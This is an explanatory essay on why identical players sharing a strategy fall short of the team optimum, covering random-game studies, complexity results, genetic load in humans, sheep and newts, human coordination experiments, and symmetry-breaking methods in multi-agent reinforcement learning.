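A shared strategy can also fall short of the optimum without randomising. Five players with five actions have 126 possible outcomes, and everyone chooses the same action in only five of them, so in 96% of such games the highest payoff belongs to an outcome that a shared strategy can't guarantee. The best shared strategy was randomised in only 47% of games this size. In about half of them, the best shared strategy is for everyone to choose the same action with certainty, even though this yields less than the optimum, as in the ten-robot game.

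### How often one search was enough

A single run found the best of the twenty results 30% to 93% of the time in random games, depending on their size, and 24% to 59% of the time in coordination games. The two methods did about equally well.

Coordination games have simpler optima but are harder to search, because every action the players could match on is a local optimum. With two players and two actions, a search that always moves uphill from a random start should reach the better match about 60% of the time. The two methods reached it in 58% and 59% of runs. With five actions, only 24% to 33% of runs reached the best match.

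Restarting helped a great deal. The best of ten runs with either method equalled the best of all twenty in at least 87% of games at every size. But some games were much harder than others. With five players and five actions, a single run of the replicator dynamics succeeded 30% of the time. If all games were equally hard, ten independent runs would all fail in fewer than 3% of games, but they all failed in 13%. The true failure rate may be higher, because a game in which all twenty runs missed the optimum doesn't count as a failure.

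### The perturbation test

Emmons and colleagues also tested how fragile the randomised optima in the random games were when players received tiny private bonuses, like the one that sends both taxis to work. They chose the most damaging bonuses, let all players switch to their best replies simultaneously, and recorded the fall in the original payoff.

The average fall was between 56% and 90%, depending on the size of the game. These percentages are hard to interpret because the payoffs range from −100 to 100. If a team earns 1 by randomising and −50 after the test, its payoff has fallen by 5,100%. If it earns −1 by randomising, the percentage has the wrong sign.

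Emmons and colleagues don't state the baseline for their percentage falls, but it is probably −100, the lowest payoff the generator can draw. In the smallest games, with two players and two actions, the three payoffs average 50, 0 and −50 when the best shared strategy randomises, and the team gets the 50 when the players choose differently. The best shared strategy earns 19 on average, and the test takes the team to the worst payoff, −50 on average. Measured from −100, the expected fall is 60%, close to the 58.9% they report for this size. Measured from zero, it would be far more than 100%.

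On that scale, the falls are larger in larger games partly because more players and actions allow more combinations, and the worst of many random draws is usually close to −100. The test is also a worst case because all the players switch completely and at once. Separate learners who take small steps usually leave a randomised equilibrium for something better.

### The gap between shared and separate strategies

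The study didn't measure how much a team loses by sharing a strategy, although the unrestricted optimum is just the largest number in the payoff table. For two players and two actions, the loss formula derived earlier gives an average loss of $100(1-\ln 2)$, or about 31 points, in the games where randomising is best. A coordinated team would average 50 points in those games, compared with 19 for a team that shares a strategy. Measured from −100, the shared strategy loses about a fifth of the optimum.

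Later work has measured similar gaps in designed tasks. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) consider agents who divide their effort among several tasks. One function scores each task from the agents' efforts on it, and another combines the scores into a team reward. The researchers compare the best reward when all agents divide their effort identically with the best when each agent may choose its own division.

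They find that the gap depends on the curvature of these functions. If a task's score is higher when the same total effort comes from fewer agents, specialists do better, unless the best identical plan already puts everyone on one task. If the score is higher when the effort is spread evenly, the gap is zero. They also trained teams on such rewards, including in simulated navigation and tag, and separate policies did better under the rewards where the theory predicted they would.

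Amir and colleagues' identical agents all divide their effort the same way, which is different from sharing a mixed strategy. Suppose four agents face four tasks, each task's score is the largest effort that any agent puts into it, and the reward is the average score. Agents who each specialise in a different task earn 1 and agents who divide their effort identically earn 0.25, so Amir and colleagues get a gap of 0.75. But if each agent picks one task at random, they complete 68% of the tasks on average, which reduces the gap to 0.32.

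In some designed tasks the gap nearly disappears as the team grows. *Incentives and Coordination in Bottleneck Models* (2018) studies agents who decide when to join a queue, where waiting in line costs more than waiting outside. If the cost of standing in line is fixed at more than twice the cost of waiting outside, the best shared strategy with many agents costs about as much as an optimal schedule. If the cost of standing in line is large relative to the number of agents, lack of coordination is a major source of inefficiency.

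### How hard the best shared strategy is to find

Given the full payoff table, the unrestricted optimum is easy to find, but the best shared strategy is hard to find even for two players. Suppose each player names one person from a crowd, and the team earns 1 if they name two different people who know each other and 0 otherwise. Naming any two acquaintances is an unrestricted optimum. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that the best shared strategy earns $1 - 1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest group whose members all know one another. Computing this payoff therefore also gives $k$, which nobody knows a fast way to find.

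Here "fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Computer scientists sort problems without a known fast method into classes:

- NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would solve everything in NP fast.
- PPAD contains search problems that are no harder than finding a fixed point of a continuous function, where a theorem guarantees that one exists.
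- PLS contains problems of finding a local optimum among discrete options by a series of improvements.
- CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS. Finding a point where gradient descent stops is among its hardest.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

The best symmetric profile is NP-hard to find, so a designer might settle for any symmetric equilibrium. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) proves that finding one is CLS-complete even with two players. Finding an exact local symmetric optimum is at least as hard, since every such optimum is a symmetric equilibrium. The result matters less in practice because it concerns exact solutions or errors that shrink exponentially with the size of the game. If a fixed error such as one part in a thousand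 is acceptable, gradient descent finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem remains in CLS with any number of players and with symmetries that exchange actions as well as players. It can be solved in polynomial time if the known symmetries leave only a fixed number of distinct kinds of action. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends the hardness result to games in which two teammates face an adversary. In the proof, the adversary receives a large payoff whenever the teammates' strategies differ noticeably, which forces the teammates to play almost symmetrically.

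Single agents with imperfect recall face similar difficulties. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) connects their problem to maximising polynomials and finds evidence of hardness, some of it based on the complexity class CLS. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) shows that finding an optimal strategy is NP-hard, even to within a fixed error and even if the agent always knows how many moves have passed.

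An easier goal is to find a strategy that no change at a single decision point would improve. According to *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026), finding such a strategy exactly is CLS-complete, even if the agent has only two actions at each decision and never faces the same decision twice without knowing it.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how hard the optimum is to find in 61 problems with forgetful agents. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum when it finishes, finished on only 28% of them. Local methods handled problems with millions of decision points. On the problems in the paper's main table where Gurobi finished, the local methods also found the optimum, usually in under a second. But Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all their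 local methods stop at a point arbitrarily far below the optimum.

### Random payoffs and designed tasks

Emmons and colleagues conclude that instability may be common if real games lack the special structure of coordination games. The sample shows that randomised optima can occur without contrived payoffs, but the 36–60% range depends on how GAMUT draws the payoffs.

Chen (2026), in *Singleton Optimality in Standard Quadratic Programs with the GOE*, studies a problem equivalent to finding the best shared strategy for two players with $n$ actions. The payoffs follow bell curves, and those for matching have twice the variance of the others. The chance that the best strategy uses more than one action is then approximately

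$$2\sqrt{2\pi}\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln n}}{n},$$

or about 11% for 100 actions and 1.3% for 1,000. If all payoffs had the same distribution, the chance would be at least 49.7% for 100 actions. The greater spread makes the best match likely to pay more than any single switch away from it. Even when the best strategy is randomised, it may use few of the available actions. For a broad range of payoff distributions, Chen and Pittel (2018), in *On sparsity of the solution to a random quadratic optimization problem*, prove that the likely number grows only as a power of the logarithm of $n$.

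The exact ties common in designed tasks can also change which strategy is best. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues' 2025 paper, two players earn 12 if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 if they match on red, and nothing if they differ. Without a prior agreement, the players have no way to single out one of the three better colours. Picking among them at random earns 4 on average, so both should choose red. GAMUT's coordination games avoid this difficulty because their random payoffs single out one best action. If the three colours paid 11.9, 12 and 12.1, players who knew the payoffs exactly could both choose the last, but slight uncertainty might still justify choosing red.

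Random problems can also be harder for local search than designed ones. One group of the 61 problems with forgetful agents models an agent that can't tell a test from real deployment. On every such problem in the main table, all the local methods reached the same payoff. On three random problems in that table, with payoffs between 0 and 1, they all fell short of solutions that Gurobi found before its time ran out. On one of these, Gurobi's solution had a payoff of 0.69, while the local methods reached between 0.55 and 0.65.

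## Natural populations and laboratory experiments with people

Some animal populations remain for generations at an equilibrium like the one in which the taxis toss fair coins. People who play similar games with the same partners usually leave such an equilibrium, and how quickly they leave depends on what they can see of one another's choices.

### Two gene variants as a two-player game

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from the egg and one from the sperm. Suppose a gene has two variants, A and B, and the fittest individuals are carriers, who have one copy of each. Let fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring relative to a carrier's, be 1 for carriers, $1-s$ for AA individuals and $1-t$ for BB individuals.

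The egg and the sperm correspond to two players, and the variant in each corresponds to an action. The payoff is common because both copies share the fate of the individual they end up in. If A makes up a share $p$ of all copies and mating is random, the egg and the sperm each contain A with probability $p$, independently of each other. Average fitness is then

$$1 - sp^2 - t(1-p)^2.$$

A copy of A is paired with another A with probability $p$, so its average fitness is $1-sp$. By the same reasoning, B's is $1-t(1-p)$. Whichever variant does better becomes more common, which lowers its own fitness, so the population returns to the point where the two are equal, $p = t/(s+t)$. This is the one-population case of the replicator dynamics. At that point, average fitness falls short of the carriers' fitness by

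$$\frac{st}{s+t}.$$

Geneticists call this shortfall the genetic load. It is given by the earlier formula for the loss of two interchangeable players, where $s$ and $t$ are the losses from the two kinds of clash. If BB individuals leave no offspring, $t = 1$ and the load is $s/(1+s)$, which is also B's share of the gene pool.

### Sickle-cell anaemia and fertile sheep

The best-known example is sickle-cell anaemia, a severe illness in people with two copies of the sickle-cell variant. People with one copy are largely healthy and have some resistance to malaria. *1LocusSim a mobile-friendly simulator for teaching population genetics* uses a fitness of 0.85 for people without the variant in parts of Africa with much malaria, and zero for people with two copies where there is no modern medical care. With these values, the variant should settle at 13% of all copies of the gene.

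The load is also 13%, so the population reaches 87% of the fitness it would have if everyone were a carrier. A fitness of zero means no surviving offspring. At this equilibrium about 76% of newborns lack the variant and only 1.7% have two copies, so the effect of malaria on people without the variant accounts for 87% of the load.

Real frequencies vary from place to place. *On the feasibility of malaria hypothesis* reports that as many as 40% of people in some African tribes are carriers and another 4% have the disease, so the variant's share is 24%. That share would be an equilibrium only if the fitness of people without the variant were about 32% below that of carriers, twice the disadvantage in the teaching example.

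Geneticists can estimate the advantage of carriers from medical records. *Resistance to malaria in humans* describes a method that compares how common carriers are among malaria patients and healthy controls. The estimated advantage is $m(1-OR)$, where $m$ is the death rate from malaria and $OR$ is the odds ratio, a measure of the carriers' risk relative to everyone else's. The estimate therefore rises and falls with malaria mortality, so the payoffs of the game change if a population eliminates malaria.

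The numbers are similar in sheep. *Heterozygote Advantage for Fecundity* uses long-run data on ovulation, litter size and lambing to estimate the fitness of ewes with the Inverdale mutation. Ewes with one copy have a fitness of 1, ewes with none 0.87, and ewes with two copies 0. The mutation should settle at about 11% of copies of the gene, and the load should also be about 11%. Both 11% figures are predictions, because data are lacking on how common the mutation is under natural conditions.

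### The crested newt

In crested and marbled newts (the genus *Triturus*), the loss is far larger. Their largest chromosome comes in two forms, 1A and 1B, and every adult has one of each. Each egg or sperm receives one form at random. *Exposing Selection and Genetic Linkage in the Evolutionary Enigmatic Balanced Lethal System* explains that a quarter of embryos therefore get two copies of 1A and a quarter get two copies of 1B. All of these die, so only the half with one of each can survive.

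This is the XOR game, with survival as the payoff. Both $s$ and $t$ are 1, so the load is one half. The population also returns to equal shares faster than in the other examples, within a generation, because every survivor has one copy of each form whatever the mixture among eggs and sperm.

Each form of the chromosome lacks working copies of some essential genes that the other form has. *Identification of Y-chromosome Turnover in Newts Fails to Support a Sex Chromosome Origin for the Triturus Balanced Lethal System* reports two such sets of genes, one found only on 1A and the other only on 1B. A chromosome with both sets would be a third action that succeeds whatever it is paired with, and it would spread. But the two forms don't exchange segments along most of their length, so ordinary recombination doesn't produce one.

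The newts puzzle biologists because natural selection should not favour a system that kills half of all offspring. The game explains why the system persists, since no change in the shares of 1A and 1B would save more embryos, but it doesn't explain how the system arose.

### Identical players who remember

Two people who play XOR repeatedly can do much better than the newts. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) studied how players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game when they don't know which of several equilibria their partners will aim for. In some of their examples, the players use what happened in earlier rounds as a precedent to coordinate and then keep coordinating.

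In repeated XOR, both players can choose each action by coin toss until their actions differ, then each keep repeating the action they last played. They use the same strategy throughout, but they play different actions from then on because their histories differ.

The players fail in the first round with probability 1/2, in the first two with probability 1/4, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so the players fail in one round on average, however long the game lasts. They average 0.90 per round over ten rounds and 0.99 over a hundred, compared with 0.5 for players who forget each round after playing it.

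Larger teams need more luck or more information to coordinate. When three players must cover three jobs, learn only whether they succeeded, and all choose at random until they do, they fail 3.5 times on average. If they can also see who chose what, a player who was alone on a job can keep it while the other two choose at random between the remaining jobs, which reduces the average to about 1.6 failures. Ten players covering ten jobs at random, and learning only whether they succeeded, would fail about 2,755 times on average.

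Precedents also help players who need to match. Suppose two people must pick the same object from a set, but have no shared names or positions for the objects. With two objects, they fail once on average, because after a mismatch exactly one of them has to switch. With three objects, they never fail more than once, because after a mismatch in the first round they can both move to the only object that neither has picked.

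Both players have to notice this solution and trust the other to notice it too. Blume and Gneezy (2000), in *An experimental investigation of optimal learning in coordination games*, tested whether people learn in this optimal way. They found evidence that people do when the task is cognitively undemanding and they are given little information. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks both hindered optimal learning. Even when there was only one optimal strategy, players did not always use it.

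### Students who took turns

*Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) reports a larger experiment with 179 students at the California Institute of Technology, using games in which players had to take different roles. In each round, two or three players simultaneously each claimed one of several amounts, such as 30 and 10 points. Everyone got what they had claimed if all the claims differed, but nobody got anything if any two matched.

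This isn't a common-payoff game, because each player would prefer the larger amount. But as in XOR, the players start out interchangeable and earn nothing until they act differently. The researchers formed new anonymous groups for each of ten matches. A match either lasted 20 rounds or had a 1 in 12 chance of ending after each round, decided by a roll of two dice.

Players can infer the others' actions from their own payoff in two-player games but not in three-player games, so the researchers compared two kinds of feedback. In some sessions players saw only their own payoffs, while in the others they also saw everyone's actions, but only after the group had succeeded once.

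| | Chance of a first success in each round, by session | Best chance with a shared strategy | Later rounds in which all claims differed | Groups that took turns perfectly after the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 40–65% | 50% | 93% | 81% |
| Three players, own payoff only | 12–20% | 22% | 34% | 3% |
| Three players, others' actions shown | 17–23% | 22% | 68% | 30% |

Most groups did about as well as independent randomising allows until their first success, and much better afterwards. Of the 360 groups that played for a fixed 20 rounds, only two never succeeded.

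Pairs usually took turns with the larger amount rather than keeping their first roles. Kuzmics and colleagues' explanation is that turn-taking makes the first success come sooner. If the winner of the larger amount kept it for the rest of the match, both players would claim it too often at the start. The same problem occurs in the last round, when no later turns can equalise the payoffs. With payoffs of 30 and 10, each player at the symmetric equilibrium claims 30 with probability 3/4, so their claims differ only 37.5% of the time. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that even very patient players lose a definite amount at any symmetric equilibrium that leaves them with unequal long-run payoffs.

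A team with a common payoff doesn't have this problem, so its members can keep whatever roles they fall into. The three-player groups probably had a harder task than such a team would, because they had to find different claims and then agree on how to rotate them. Those who saw only their own payoffs also couldn't tell which player had failed to move as expected.

### Groups with a single shared goal

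The players did share one goal in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011). The researchers put 106 students at Indiana University into 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. A computer picked a target between 51 and 100, and each member submitted a number from 0 to 50 without talking to the others. The group succeeded when the numbers added up to the target. The students received course credit instead of money, and a group that solved its games quickly could leave sooner.

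After each round, everyone received the same feedback. In five of the ten games it gave only the direction of the error ("too high"), and in the other five it also gave the size ("too high by 17"). A game ended after 15 rounds if the group had not solved it. The average number of rounds was as follows.

| Group size | Size of error given | Only direction given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 people | 4.3 | 6.8 |
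| 4 to 7 people | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| 10 or more people | 11.1 | 12.0 |

When a group of 17 is one short of the target, exactly one member has to add 1. If all members must follow the same rule, the best one is to add 1 with probability 1/17, which succeeds 38% of the time, as with the robots at the narrow door.

Under a shared rule, each member would make an equal part of the correction and randomise over any remainder. When the error divided evenly among the members, this rule would have solved the game at once, but on average only 15% of small-group members and none of the large-group members followed it.

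Members of large groups instead began to differ, with some still adjusting their numbers and others changing theirs little or not at all. Each person became more consistent as a game went on. Large groups reached the target sooner when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted. In interviews, many members of large groups said they stopped reacting near the target because they expected someone else to make the final correction.

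This could go wrong if too many people stopped. At least one member of each large group also tried to offset an expected overreaction by moving the wrong way, and the groups would have finished sooner without these attempts.

The evidence on roles comes from only four large groups. In these groups, greater differences between members were associated with faster solutions, but the association doesn't show which caused which. In the small groups, members became more alike over successive games, and differences between them didn't predict faster solutions. Roberts and Goldstone suggest that people specialise because large groups are harder to coordinate.

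All groups also improved with practice. The researchers simulated several simple rules for playing the games in which the feedback gave only the direction. In the rule that best matched the students, each player keeps the same step size and shortens it only when the feedback changes direction. Simulated groups using this rule took 10.3 rounds on average, and the students took 10.5.

### Market entry, where players have separate payoffs

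Players can also sort themselves into roles when they have no common payoff and little to gain from doing so. In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004), six players repeatedly chose whether to enter a market. Staying out paid \$8. A lone entrant earned \$10.20, two entrants earned \$8.20 each, and each further entrant reduced every entrant's payoff by another \$2.

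In a deterministic equilibrium, two players enter and four stay out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22 and expects to earn \$8. Moving from the symmetric to the deterministic equilibrium raises the group's total earnings by only 40 cents per round, less than 1%. The group would earn the most with a single entrant, but then any other player could gain 20 cents by entering too.

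Earlier experiments had found entry rates close to equilibrium on average, but no group had settled into an equilibrium. Duffy and Hopkins suspected that the games had been too short or changed too often. They proved that players who follow either of two standard learning models eventually split into those who always enter and those who never do, because the randomised equilibria are saddle points. They then ran nine sessions of 100 rounds with 54 students at the University of Pittsburgh.

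In three sessions, the students saw only their own payoffs and didn't know they were playing against other people. In another three, they knew the payoff rule and saw how many players had entered. In the last three, they also saw what each player, identified by number, had done.

The only groups that fully sorted were ones whose members saw individual choices. One was fully sorted from round 54 to the end, another from round 85, and the third for just seven rounds. In the first of these, three players competed for the two places, and their average payoff fell to \$6.20 over one ten-round stretch before one of them gave up.

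The researchers compared the treatments using an index of how unequally entry was spread across players. The index is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.67 if two players do all the entering. Over the last ten rounds it averaged 0.65 with individual choices shown, 0.62 with own payoffs only and 0.50 with the number of entrants shown. So even students who knew nothing about the other players came close to sorting after 100 rounds, and knowing the number of entrants didn't help.

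The benefit of seeing individual choices was unexpected, because neither learning model uses this information. Duffy and Hopkins suggest that players may have tried to build reputations as entrants, which is only possible if others can recognise them. The size of the effect is uncertain because each treatment had only three sessions, but the three-player groups in Kuzmics and colleagues' experiment also coordinated better when they could see one another's actions.

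### Why the newts keep losing half their embryos

A chromosome never switches between 1A and 1B, so in one sense each has a permanent role. The loss arises because fertilisation pairs chromosomes at random. People face the same problem whenever they change partners. The students in Kuzmics and colleagues' experiment had to find their roles again in every new match, even though most pairs had taken turns successfully in the previous one.

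In one of their sessions, an average of 65% of the pairs that had not yet succeeded did so each round, more than expected from independent coin tosses. Kuzmics and colleagues attribute this partly to chance, but also consider whether students carried their last role into the next match. With ten students, five in each role, a randomly chosen partner has the other role with probability 5/9. This probability falls towards one half as the population grows, so in a large population with random pairing, permanent roles work no better than coin tosses.

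The students could do better because each match kept the same partners together for several rounds, so they could act on what had just happened. An egg and a sperm meet only once, and if the embryo dies, its death doesn't affect which form the next sperm carries to the next egg.

A breeder can sometimes supply the missing coordination. If AA and BB animals are both fertile, the breeder can keep them in separate lines and cross AA females with BB males, so that all the offspring are carriers. Mating those offspring with one another brings back the random mixture, so the breeder has to maintain both lines. This is impossible with crested newts, because embryos with two copies of the same form die before hatching.

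## Experiments with trained agents and language models

Experiments with trained agents show several different faults, which are easiest to tell apart in the XOR game:

- At the randomised equilibrium, both agents toss fair coins and score one half on average.
- With identical deterministic choices, both agents always take the same action and score 0. This isn't an equilibrium, since either agent could raise the payoff to 1 by switching.
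- With incompatible conventions, each team scores 1 among its own members, but one team gives the first action to player 1 and another gives it to player 2. If player 1 comes from one team and player 2 from the other, they take the same action and score 0.

An average score may not distinguish teams that settle on a convention from agents who randomise. If half of all teams settle on each of two conventions, pairs of agents drawn from different teams score one half on average, as do agents who toss coins.

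### Central training and shared parameters

Most developers of cooperative agents use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm has access to the full state of the environment and every agent's observations. In a common design, it uses them to train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the team can still expect. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic estimated. After training, the developer discards the critic, and each agent chooses its actions based on its own observations.

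Central training doesn't coordinate the agents' random draws when they act after training. Fu and colleagues write the team's policy as a product of the agents' separate action probabilities, the same form as a mixed-strategy profile. Under parameter sharing, every factor comes from the same network, so in the XOR game training can at best lead both agents to choose each action with probability one half.

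Value decomposition, another popular form of central training, has trouble with XOR for a different reason. It scores each agent's actions separately and combines these scores into a team score. The best joint actions must be exactly those in which every agent takes an action with its highest score. XOR has two best joint actions, so each agent's two actions would have to tie. But then the matching combinations would also count as best, although their payoff is 0.

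Therefore, no set of scores can reproduce the payoffs of XOR, even if the agents have separate networks. Fu and colleagues fitted three methods of this kind to the four payoffs, and all three left some error. The error comes from how the methods represent payoffs, not from randomising. The agents can still succeed, because scores that underrate one of the two good combinations can lead them to the other.

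Bridge, from the same paper, is a version of XOR with many steps. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places, so one must step aside for the other. At every step they receive a penalty that grows with their distance from their goals. Over three training runs, agents with a shared policy averaged −0.64. Agents with separate policies averaged −0.48, the best possible score, and so did agents with a shared policy that also received each agent's identity number as an input. Sharing a policy probably lowered the average by only 0.16 because the agents could try again, as in repeated XOR, where one lucky round is enough to separate the players. Two value-decomposition methods scored −1.18 and −1.48.

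Identity numbers also helped on most of the StarCraft battle maps that Fu and colleagues tried. On one map they raised the median win rate from 35% to 89%. On another they made little difference, with a median of about 92% without them and 91% with them, but fully separate networks won only 13% of the time. The researchers suspect that model size explains this poor result, since separate networks have more parameters in total and less data for each. These battles are weaker evidence about symmetry than Bridge is, because agents in different positions already have different observations.

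### Random numbers that rank the agents

Identity numbers work only if someone assigns them. Patil and colleagues instead let the agents rank themselves. At every time step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the others. All agents run the same network, which uses attention, a mechanism that weights pieces of information before combining them. Each agent gives no weight to teammates with lower numbers than its own.

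The agent with the highest number ignores all its teammates, the agent with the lowest number considers all of them, and each agent in between considers a different set. Every agent considers all the tasks, such as landmarks to reach or enemies to attack. The agents share the same parameters, but they can act differently from one another because each processes different information. At the next step they draw new numbers, which gives a new ranking.

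The broadcast matters as much as the randomness, because it lets the players in the XOR game compare their numbers, so the one with the higher number can take one action and the one with the lower number can take the other.

This fails only if two players draw the same number. If $n$ players each broadcast $k$ random bits, the probability that all their numbers differ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{2^k}\right).$$

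Two players with one random bit each draw different numbers half the time, and with ten bits each they do so 99.9% of the time. Ten players with ten bits each all draw different numbers 96% of the time. Patil and colleagues state that the probability of all players drawing different numbers is also the best possible chance of success for identical players in the larger XOR game, where $n$ players must choose $n$ different actions. The best possible chance is actually slightly higher, because players can still toss private coins after a tie. Two players with one bit each would then succeed three quarters of the time. The trained agents draw from a continuous range, so ties practically never occur.

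The researchers compared their method with six standard ones and with the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), in which the agents choose in a fixed order and each sees the earlier choices. They ran every trained policy first with agents taking their most probable action, then with agents sampling actions from the policy's probabilities. Each cell below gives the two success rates in that order.

| Method | Two players, two actions | Three players, three actions | Trained with two players and three actions, tested with three players |
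|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard methods | 0 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |
| MAT | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.44 |
| Random ranking | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Random ranking replaced by unstructured noise | 0 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |

In the two-player results, the baselines reached 0.5 only when they sampled their actions, and all six scored 0 when they took their most probable action. Patil and colleagues summarise these results inaccurately when they say that deterministic baselines level off near 0.5.

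The same trained policy can thus lose payoff in two ways, depending on how the developer runs it. Agents who sample their actions play the randomised equilibrium, and their score of 0.22 with three players is $3!/3^3$, the best that any shared strategy can achieve. Agents who take their most probable action all make the same choice and always fail, so a developer who removes the randomness after training to make the agents more predictable would reduce their payoff to zero.

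MAT also solved the game, although the paper's introduction claims this only for the random ranking. Unlike the random ranking, MAT needs a fixed order of the agents, which somebody has to supply if the agents are identical.

In the transfer test, random ranking scored 0 even when the agents sampled, which is worse than choosing actions at random. A likely explanation is that two players need only two different actions. If they learn one action for the higher number and another for the lower, a third player has to repeat one of them. In that case, the team learned a convention that works for two players but can't work for three, rather than learning a randomised equilibrium or failing to break symmetry.

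Larger teams are also hard to train. Five players who choose among five actions at random succeed only 4% of the time, so they rarely receive a reward to learn from. At this size, training didn't converge even when the researchers added rewards for partial progress.

Transfer worked better where the environment gave the agents more information. In one simulated task, agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Patil and colleagues trained a team of four and tested the policy with two to eight agents, where it did better than two rival methods that also accept different team sizes. In a second task, agents collected food that reappeared in random places. The policy did about as well without the ranking in this task, because the food's changing locations already gave the agents different observations.

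The ranking made the largest difference in StarCraft. The researchers trained agents in a battle with five units on each side and tested them, without further training, in a battle with eight. Agents with the ranking won 49.7% of the larger battles, while agents without it won none. Agents with dropout, which switches off random parts of each agent's network, also won none. Dropout is unstructured noise, meaning that no agent knows how it has affected the others.

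The two versions that won no larger battles had won every battle of the size they were trained on, while agents with the ranking had won 83% of those. The two versions could therefore coordinate, but what they had learned didn't carry over to a larger battle, so their 0% doesn't show a randomised equilibrium. The finding that the ranking helps with such transfers is useful, but XOR is much better evidence that the ranking breaks symmetry.

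### Teams with incompatible conventions

Agents may also have to work with partners from a team that somebody else trained. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose a, b or c and both receive the payoff shown.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | −2 | 1 |
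| b | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team trained on its own will learn to play either a or b together, and earn 2. The two actions are symmetric in the game, so about half of all teams should learn each. Partners from different teams are then equally likely to earn 2 or −2, for an average of 0. If every team always played c, partners would earn 1 whichever team they came from.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a training method for this problem, in 2020. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings of actions and observations that leave the rules unchanged. In every training episode, the algorithm applies a random symmetry to each agent independently. In this game, the only symmetry that changes anything swaps a and b. If a team tries to play a together, one member's a becomes a b half the time, so the team earns 0 on average. Playing c still earns 1, so the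 team learns to play c.

Other-play does not help when every good plan contains an arbitrary choice. In XOR, randomly swapping one player's actions gives every pair of strategies an expected payoff of one half, so training has no basis for preferring one pair over another. The developer also has to know the symmetries in advance, and even then separately trained teams may learn different rules. For example, if two players repeatedly try to pull the same one of two levers and have just succeeded, they will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. A player who repeats will fail with a partner who switches, and no relabelling of the levers turns one rule into the other.

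Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, therefore extended other-play to a wider set of relabellings. These must turn good policies into other good policies, but they need not preserve the rules of the game. For example, two conventions may lead through different states and give rewards at different times, yet produce the same total reward.

A computer can learn such relabellings from play. The researchers trained several teams in the ordinary way and froze their policies. They then swapped two actions and trained a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still scored well. They kept the relabellings that best preserved the score and used them for other-play.

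Other-play was tested in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. Out of a possible 25 points, ordinary teams scored 24.04 with their own partners and 4.02 with partners from other teams. Half of these mixed pairs scored about 0.12 or less. Other-play raised the score with partners from other teams to 8.61 when it used all 120 symmetries of the rules, and to 21.64 when it used only 11 learned relabellings. Neither version lowered the score with own partners by more than 0.3.

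The loss was far larger in Overcooked V2, a cooking game. The agents' score with unfamiliar partners rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but their score with their own partners fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents now did poorly with both kinds of partner.

In all these cases the ordinary teams play close to the optimum among themselves. They do badly with strangers because they follow an arbitrary convention that strangers don't share, whereas agents stuck at a randomised equilibrium have no convention to follow.

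### How entropy makes partners compatible

An entropy bonus, which rewards agents for being unpredictable, can cause one of the two faults and prevent the other. A strong enough bonus keeps separate learners in XOR at the coin flip, as in the learning models. But Forkel and colleagues prove that a strong enough bonus prevents separately trained teams from adopting incompatible conventions.

The reason is that, above some strength, learning has only one resting point. Relabelling the game by one of its symmetries maps resting points to resting points, so every symmetry must leave this one unchanged. The policy at this point therefore doesn't arbitrarily favour one equivalent action over another. All training runs also end at this policy, so agents from different runs are interchangeable.

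The proof assumes that learners have a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation and follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to noisy steps of ordinary size. Forkel and colleagues have since found a mistake in the proof of that extension and now offer the extension as a conjecture.

Unpredictable agents score poorly, so the researchers removed the randomness after training by having each agent take its most probable action. This recovers the lost payoff as long as the best action still has the highest probability. It worked very well in Hanabi. The table gives average scores after this step, with a bonus of 0.01 in the weak condition and 0.05 in the strong one (0.08 for five players).

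| Players | Weak bonus, own partners | Weak bonus, unfamiliar partners | Strong bonus, own partners | Strong bonus, unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

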